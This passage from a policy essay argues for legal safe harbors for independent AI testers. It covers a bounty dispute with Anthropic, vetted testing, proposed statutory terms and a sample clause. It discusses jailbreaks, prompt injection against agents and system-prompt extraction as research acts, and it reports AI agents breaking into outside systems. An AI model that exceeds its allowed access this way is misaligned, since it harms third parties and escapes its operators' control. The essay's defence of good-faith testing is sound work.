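Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral said it had followed best practice. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for The Washington Post, thought that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software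 better.

The public accounts do not specify which rules Anthropic thought Cathedral had broken, but two seem likely to matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a service provider owns, operates or controls. The bounty rules of May 2026 omit this exclusion, so Cathedral could argue that the software was a legitimate route into Anthropic's own data. But if the software ran on a vendor's servers, Anthropic could not give permission on the vendor's behalf.

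The other rule lets participants exploit a flaw only as much as is needed to prove it exists, and requires them to avoid accessing data that the flaw exposes. Cathedral may have needed to see some of the salary details and chat messages it reached to show how serious the problem was, since a company can easily dismiss a claim that an outsider might have reached something important. Anthropic could reply that one harmless record would have been enough.

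A neutral person might be able to settle that disagreement, but Anthropic's rules let Anthropic decide. Anthropic does not appear to have sued Cathedral, but it did inform federal officials about the intrusion. Its safe harbor does not rule this out, because it covers only legal action by Anthropic. A researcher who wants protection from a police investigation would need broader wording, such as GitHub's promise on notifying law enforcement.

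### Vetted access or open permission

AI companies have good reasons to prefer testers they have approved. Anthropic argues that legitimate and harmful hacking can look alike, and that they differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. It therefore expected Fable 5 to block requests for penetration testing and red teaming until it had better ways of limiting access to "known good actors". A public promise that anyone may bypass those blocks would undermine them.

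Publicity can also make a jailbreak more dangerous. One of the four factors in Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public jailbreak gets the highest score on that factor, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Companies that accept this reasoning will want testers to sign nondisclosure agreements.

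There is also a practical argument against open programs, which might attract thousands of reports of weaknesses the company already knows about. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that all the models then in use could be jailbroken to some extent. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that program was limited to invited participants for the sake of timely feedback.

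Researchers argue that a company shouldn't choose who examines it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that applicants to OpenAI's programs had a better chance of joining if they knew people at the company, and that others might get no reply. They compared this to the conflict of interest when a company chooses its own auditor. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI commissions its red team network's work and can assign it to the researchers it prefers, and that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

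Vetted testers may also be less willing to publish findings that embarrass the company if they want to be invited back. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) warned that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Researchers rejected from a private program still face that threat.

Vetting is most justified when a test could produce something dangerous, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon. Even then, a university or public body could check a tester's identity and security instead of the company, which would keep control of its systems. Vetting is much less useful for studies of bias, bad medical advice or a chatbot's treatment of suicidal users. The models' answers in these studies are rarely useful to criminals, and researchers need independence most here because the results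 may damage a company's reputation without revealing a bug it can fix.

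## What a law protecting AI testing would have to say

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors or injured third parties, so only legislation can protect testers from them. Stanford HAI called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers in 2025. Companies may not act voluntarily, since several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their practices until the government made them.

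Belgium and Portugal exempt some security research and Germany has drafted an exemption, but no bill in Congress or the EU appears to protect independent researchers who study how AI models behave. Klyman and colleagues suggested building on the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, an American bill on researchers' access to social media data. Section 9 of the bill would create a safe harbor for research on social media, but it probably would not cover AI services. Adding AI services to the safe harbor would not be enough, because social media researchers mostly collect what others have posted, while AI testers themselves get the model to produce harmful material.

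### Which flaws count

A law limited to security flaws would be easier to pass and apply. Lawmakers could borrow an existing definition, and the agencies that handle software bugs could take the reports. The term "behavioral flaw" is vaguer, and almost anyone who dislikes a chatbot's answer could claim to have found one.

A law that protected only security testing would not cover much of what independent researchers do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says they test for problems including fake intimate images, inaccuracy, discrimination, toxicity and copyright infringement, and that existing protections generally don't cover these. Researchers often can't tell in advance which kind of flaw they will find.

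The law could cover research into both security flaws and bias, but allow more intrusive methods only for security flaws. Researchers studying bias need to get past a model's refusals but have no reason to bypass a password. The vagueness of "bias" would then matter less, because a dubious claim to be studying it would excuse little more than sending odd prompts through an ordinary account.

Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect testing for every kind of output that a provider's usage policy forbids. That gives testers a clear list, but a provider could shrink the protection by editing its policy. A statute should have its own list of harms, such as injury, discrimination, deception and help with crime, and also protect testing for anything else the usage policy forbids.

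### Who qualifies

The law could protect anyone who follows the rules, as Belgium and Portugal do, or only people approved in advance. Approval tells a provider whose unusual requests to tolerate, and it limits dangerous tests to people who can store the results safely. A regulator could grant approval instead of the provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators approve the researchers who can request internal data from the largest online platforms.

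Requiring advance approval is a problem because people often find flaws by chance. A journalist who notices a chatbot encouraging self-harm cannot apply retroactively. Freelancers may also lack an institution to vouch for them, as the Digital Services Act requires.

However, approval can bring much deeper access. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Marius Hobbhahn of the testing company Apollo Research asked senators in September 2026 to consider requiring developers to give qualified independent researchers the same access as employees. With that access, researchers could find things that nobody can see from an ordinary account.

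A law could use both approaches. Anyone who tested carefully would be free from liability, and approved researchers would also be protected from account bans and allowed to run the most dangerous tests.

### Which acts the law should cover

If the law listed permitted techniques, testers would know exactly what they could do, but the list would soon be out of date. General wording, such as "bypassing a safeguard", would last longer, but courts would have to decide more of what it covers. General wording with a few named exclusions, such as stealing passwords or overloading a service, seems the better choice for AI.

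The Belgian and Portuguese rules both exclude social engineering, which normally means tricking people into giving up information or access. If an AI law copied that exclusion, a prosecutor could apply it to the many jailbreaks that work by persuading or deceiving a chatbot. The law should specify that the term applies only to deceiving people.

Returning after a ban (act D) is the hardest act to legislate for. A law that always protected it would prevent providers from excluding anyone who claimed to be doing research, but a law that never did would let a provider end an unwelcome study by closing one account. One compromise would protect returning researchers only if the provider had banned them for protected research and had not answered their appeal within a set time. They could use a pseudonym but not another real person's identity.

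### How careful testers have to be

Any workable law would require testers to use the least intrusive method that can show the flaw. The law should say whether testers must ask permission first, because a court might otherwise treat asking as the less intrusive method. A sensible rule would excuse them from asking if they use only their own accounts and data.

Reporting deadlines should depend on the danger. Researchers should report a leak of personal data within a day or so. Behavioral flaws can take weeks to recognize, so the reporting period for them should start once the team has confirmed a pattern.

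Publication is more contentious, because providers want time to fix a flaw and researchers don't want a provider to bury it. A 90-day delay, as in ordinary software research, would suit most cases, and the tester could announce immediately that a flaw exists while withholding the details needed to exploit it. The delay should end automatically, because some jailbreaks never get a complete fix. The best argument against this is that a jailbreak that helps people make weapons may be just as dangerous after 90 days. A public authority could extend the delay in such cases, but the provider should not have that power.

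The law should also let researchers warn other companies, since one jailbreak may work on several models. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American organizations broad legal protection when they share information for cybersecurity purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that it is much less clear whether sharing information about other AI flaws is protected.

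### Which liabilities to remove

A complete safe harbor would have to cover hacking, anti-circumvention and trade secret claims, as well as breach of contract. Removing only criminal liability would be simplest, but a provider could still sue over a test that the legislature had decided to allow. Removing one kind of civil claim wouldn't be enough either. Klyman and colleagues supported an exemption from American anti-circumvention law, but warned that researchers would still face claims under the CFAA.

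Providers would object most to losing contract claims, since they offer their services only on certain terms. But there are precedents for overriding such terms. The United States bans clauses that stop customers from publishing reviews, and the EU protects the right to study a program. A right to test a hosted model would go further than either, because the provider has to run the model for the tester. It would be fair to require testers to keep paying for what they use.

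The law should preserve third parties' legal claims. If a tester exposes someone's medical records, that person should be able to seek compensation, even if the tester meant well.

An American statute would also have to override state law, or a tester who was safe under federal law might still face charges in Texas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. That might not help testers, because they could be charged under computer crime laws, which are not specific to AI.

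### Account bans

If the law removes liability but puts no limits on account bans, a provider can still stop most research. But providers often have to act quickly and with little information, and a law that made them wait for proof before banning anyone would also help criminals.

The law could let a provider suspend an account immediately but require it to give a reason and restore the account promptly if the tester shows that the work was protected. The provider could not ban testers for publishing unwelcome results. Approved researchers could register their accounts beforehand, and the provider would need a specific safety reason to suspend a registered account. These rules would create more work for providers than a promise not to sue, so it might be reasonable to apply them only to the largest providers.

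### Who has to prove what

The law's wording determines who has to prove good faith. If the law defines good-faith testing as authorized access, as the German draft did, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant was not doing such testing. If the law treats good faith as a defense, defendants in the United States usually have to prove it.

Testers know their own purposes and keep the records, so it makes sense to ask them for some evidence of good faith. But police who seize a tester's computers may take that evidence too. A fair rule would require the tester to produce basic evidence, such as a report to the provider or notes from the test, and then require the prosecutor to disprove good faith.

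The law would have to let researchers seek early dismissal of civil suits, because a company with a weak claim can still outspend them. California already lets people sued over their speech on public issues ask for early dismissal, and they can normally recover their legal fees if they succeed. A testing law could give researchers the same protections.

### Testing across borders

A country can refuse to extradite people for conduct its law permits, instruct its courts not to enforce foreign contract judgments that punish protected research, and apply its protection for testers even if the provider's terms choose California law. These measures would not give a tester immunity everywhere, which no country can do.

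The EU could do more by requiring every member state to exempt the same research. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which the United States and Switzerland have also joined, leaves room for such an exemption because it lets countries limit the basic access offense to people with dishonest intent.

### A sample clause

The following clause is meant to protect someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account (act A) and a careful tester who comes across a stranger's data (act E), but not a company that copies a model to build a rival (act C).

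> A person who tests an AI system is neither criminally liable nor liable to the provider for the test if the person:
>
> 1. tests mainly to find or measure a flaw, including harmful, biased or false output, and to report it;
> 2. bypasses an access control protecting other people's data or systems only if there are concrete signs of a security flaw, and only as far as necessary to confirm it;
> 3. takes reasonable steps to use only their own data, or data from people who have agreed;
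> 4. stops on reaching anyone else's data, keeps only what is necessary to describe the flaw, and tells the provider within 72 hours;
> 5. reports any other flaw to the provider or a public authority before publishing it, and withholds details that would help an attacker for up to 90 days; and
> 6. does not use the outputs to build or improve a model, except for a tool that detects flaws and does not compete with the provider's products.

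Act A, in which a researcher finds a jailbreak, reports it and later publishes the results, meets every condition. A hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun and reports whatever works is a harder case. The word "mainly" might exclude the hobbyist, which would be a pity, since the provider gets the same report. Courts could avoid this problem by treating a quick and complete report as strong evidence of the right purpose.

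In an example of act E, a tester sets up two accounts and tries a prompt injection on an agent in one of them. The agent returns a stranger's email because of a flaw the tester did not know about. The tester stops, writes a description without copying the email, and reports it the next day. The clause protects this tester but would not protect someone who repeated the test knowing that more strangers' emails might appear.

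A rule that testers must stop after one success conflicts with what companies ask for. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time, which a single success cannot show. The law could solve this by requiring the provider to investigate a credible report and repeat the test on its own accounts.

A company that trains a competing model on the answers clearly fails condition 6. But suppose a university collects a million answers for a real safety study and publishes them, and a startup then trains a rival model on the data. If the university lost its protection, it would be liable for what the startup did. If the startup faced no consequences, companies could sponsor academic studies to get the data they wanted. The provider might have no good claim against the startup, because the startup never accepted the provider's terms and the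 answers may not be protected by copyright. The clause cannot solve this problem by itself. Universities could share such data only with researchers who agree not to train competing models, though this would make results harder to check.

The exception for tools that detect flaws is also hard to apply. A small firm might train a filter on Claude's dangerous answers and sell it to hospitals, and the filter would lose its protection if Anthropic started selling one too. A limit on the number of queries would not separate researchers from copiers any better, because a thorough study of bias can take more queries than a small extraction.

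Extracting hidden instructions (act B) would usually qualify if the tester was checking for a leak. Entering a server (act F) would qualify only within the limits of condition 2, and stealing a key would remain a crime. The clause would not cover returning after a ban (act D), which would need the separate rule described above.

### Testing for illegal images

Some output, most seriously child sexual abuse material, is illegal to create or possess, whatever the purpose. US law bans sexually explicit images of real children, including realistic fakes of identifiable children. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that another federal offense covers obscene generated images even if they depict no real child. According to Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), some AI-generated material is constitutionally protected speech, but other material, including fake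 pornographic images of teenage girls, is not. A tester cannot know beforehand which kind of image a model will produce, so even an expert lawyer might be unable to say whether a test would be a crime.

A provider's permission cannot solve this, because a provider cannot waive criminal law. American providers must also report apparent abuse material they find. Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report all of it, including images that are legal, to a system that was already getting over 30 million reports a year. A tester could therefore be reported even if the provider had invited the test.

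Testers can check some related safeguards without asking for an illegal image, and the Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises making tests as realistic as the law allows. But such tests leave some doubt about whether the model would produce an illegal image. In an essay quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argued that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from testing.

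Stanford researchers have asked Congress for a safe harbor, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn also called for immediate hearings after the scandal over Grok's images. These proposals mainly concern companies testing their own models. Pixel Envy agreed that the law should change, but doubted that xAI was very interested in making its model safer. If so, a law protecting only companies would do little where testing is most needed, and outside researchers would need protection too.

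Britain has chosen to authorize selected testers. The government wants technology firms and child safety charities to be able to check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill lets ministers make regulations giving authorized people a defense to the relevant offenses, according to a memorandum from the UK Parliament. A letter from the responsible minister, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government also planned an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

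The bill has since become law, as Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports. According to the Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law also created an offense aimed at AI models optimized to produce abuse images. As of August 2026, that offense was not yet in force in England and Wales.

Requiring approval makes sense here even if the rest of the law protects anyone who behaves carefully. Otherwise, anyone caught with abuse images could claim to have been testing a model, and the images can harm real children whose faces appear in them. Under the British approach, the government chooses the testers, so a charity that criticizes ministers might worry about losing its authorization, and journalists and freelancers may never get one. Having a few approved testers still seems better than having none for the most dangerous tests, and an independent body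 with published criteria would reduce the risk of unfair selection.

### What American legislators have done

The state laws passed so far on the most capable AI models regulate developers and offer testers no protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had each enacted one by August. None of the ten creates an offense for researchers or contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

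The bills could still affect researchers through the providers' filters. Most require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. The thresholds are high, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But Disclose.io argues that a developer required to show it is managing such a risk will look at what its model could do in theory, and will have another reason to refuse requests that resemble hacking. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that providers already refused such requests before the bills existed. The laws' effect would be hard to measure.

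The wording on cyberattacks differs between states. A Michigan bill covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the owner of the target agreed to the test. Under Connecticut's law, access counts as a cyberattack only if it was without permission or went beyond it, and if it corrupted data or a system or made them unavailable. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack, and Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states. However, the definition only affects which risks developers must plan for, and does not stop them from treating a test as misuse.

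Connecticut's definition gives even less protection to people who test a model against the provider's wishes, because they lack permission. To protect them, a legislature would have to add that good-faith research counts as authorized.

The most relevant congressional proposal of fall 2026 could make some researchers' position worse. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, after companies' AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside systems. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while LaCasse describes only plans to introduce it.

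The CFAA requires intent, and the senators want to fill the gap this leaves. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped develop the department's policy on good-faith research, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not use the current CFAA to bring charges over these incidents. No one at the companies had told the agents to hack anyone.

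*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a bill proposed by US senators would make operators criminally and civilly liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and they did not take reasonable precautions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarizes the plan as liability for reckless design and deployment.

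A researcher who runs an agent would probably count as an operator. If the agent got into a stranger's files, the researcher's lack of intent might no longer be a sufficient defense. A prosecutor could argue that releasing an agent with so much freedom was reckless. Researchers who build and share testing agents might also count as developers, and they could hardly deny knowing that a tool made to find security flaws can hack. Their defense would depend on what precautions a court considered reasonable. News reports about the bill mention no exception for research.

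Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting consumers sue the developers and deployers of agents that commit cyberattacks, LaCasse reports. Without an exception for testing, this could give the victims of a test that went wrong another way to sue the tester. But greater liability might also make companies more interested in outside testing, since they would want evidence that their precautions were reasonable.

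In the defense act for 2024, Congress told the Defense Department to create a bug bounty for AI models, but only for security flaws. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment that would extend the bounty to unsafe behavior. This would be useful, but a bounty permits testing only on the systems it includes.

### Objections to a safe harbor

One worry is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that hostile foreign powers will find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules. Their claim that safety testing adds no risk is too strong, because a published jailbreak can help people who would never have found it themselves. But the delay before publication reduces that risk. Someone who sells stolen data or extorts money would not meet the conditions for protection, though police might sometimes spend longer on a case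 because a suspect falsely claimed to be a researcher.

Companies that copy models might pose as researchers. Large copiers already use thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the risk of legal action doesn't seem to deter them. A limit on account bans would help them more than protection from legal action, because it could give them extra days to collect a model's answers. This is a good reason to let providers suspend suspicious accounts immediately and to reserve stronger protection for approved researchers.

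Providers would also have to read more reports, answer appeals and allow some traffic they would rather block. The expense seems modest for a large company compared with running its models, but a startup with ten employees could struggle. The law could exempt small providers from having to answer appeals but still bar them from suing good-faith testers.

The Justice Department's charging policy cannot stop a lawsuit or a state prosecution against someone who tests AI models in good faith. The most persuasive objection to a new law is that it might be unnecessary because prosecutors already leave such testers alone. Prosecutors can also adapt to new technology faster than a legislature can. After the 2024 copyright decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws, but the charging policy had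 not changed by May 2026.

A badly written law could leave testers worse off than they are now. If it protected only certain tests, courts might assume that other tests were illegal, even though an ordinary jailbreak is probably not a crime under current law. The law should therefore state that it does not make any conduct illegal, and that a tester who fails to meet one of its conditions keeps every other defense.
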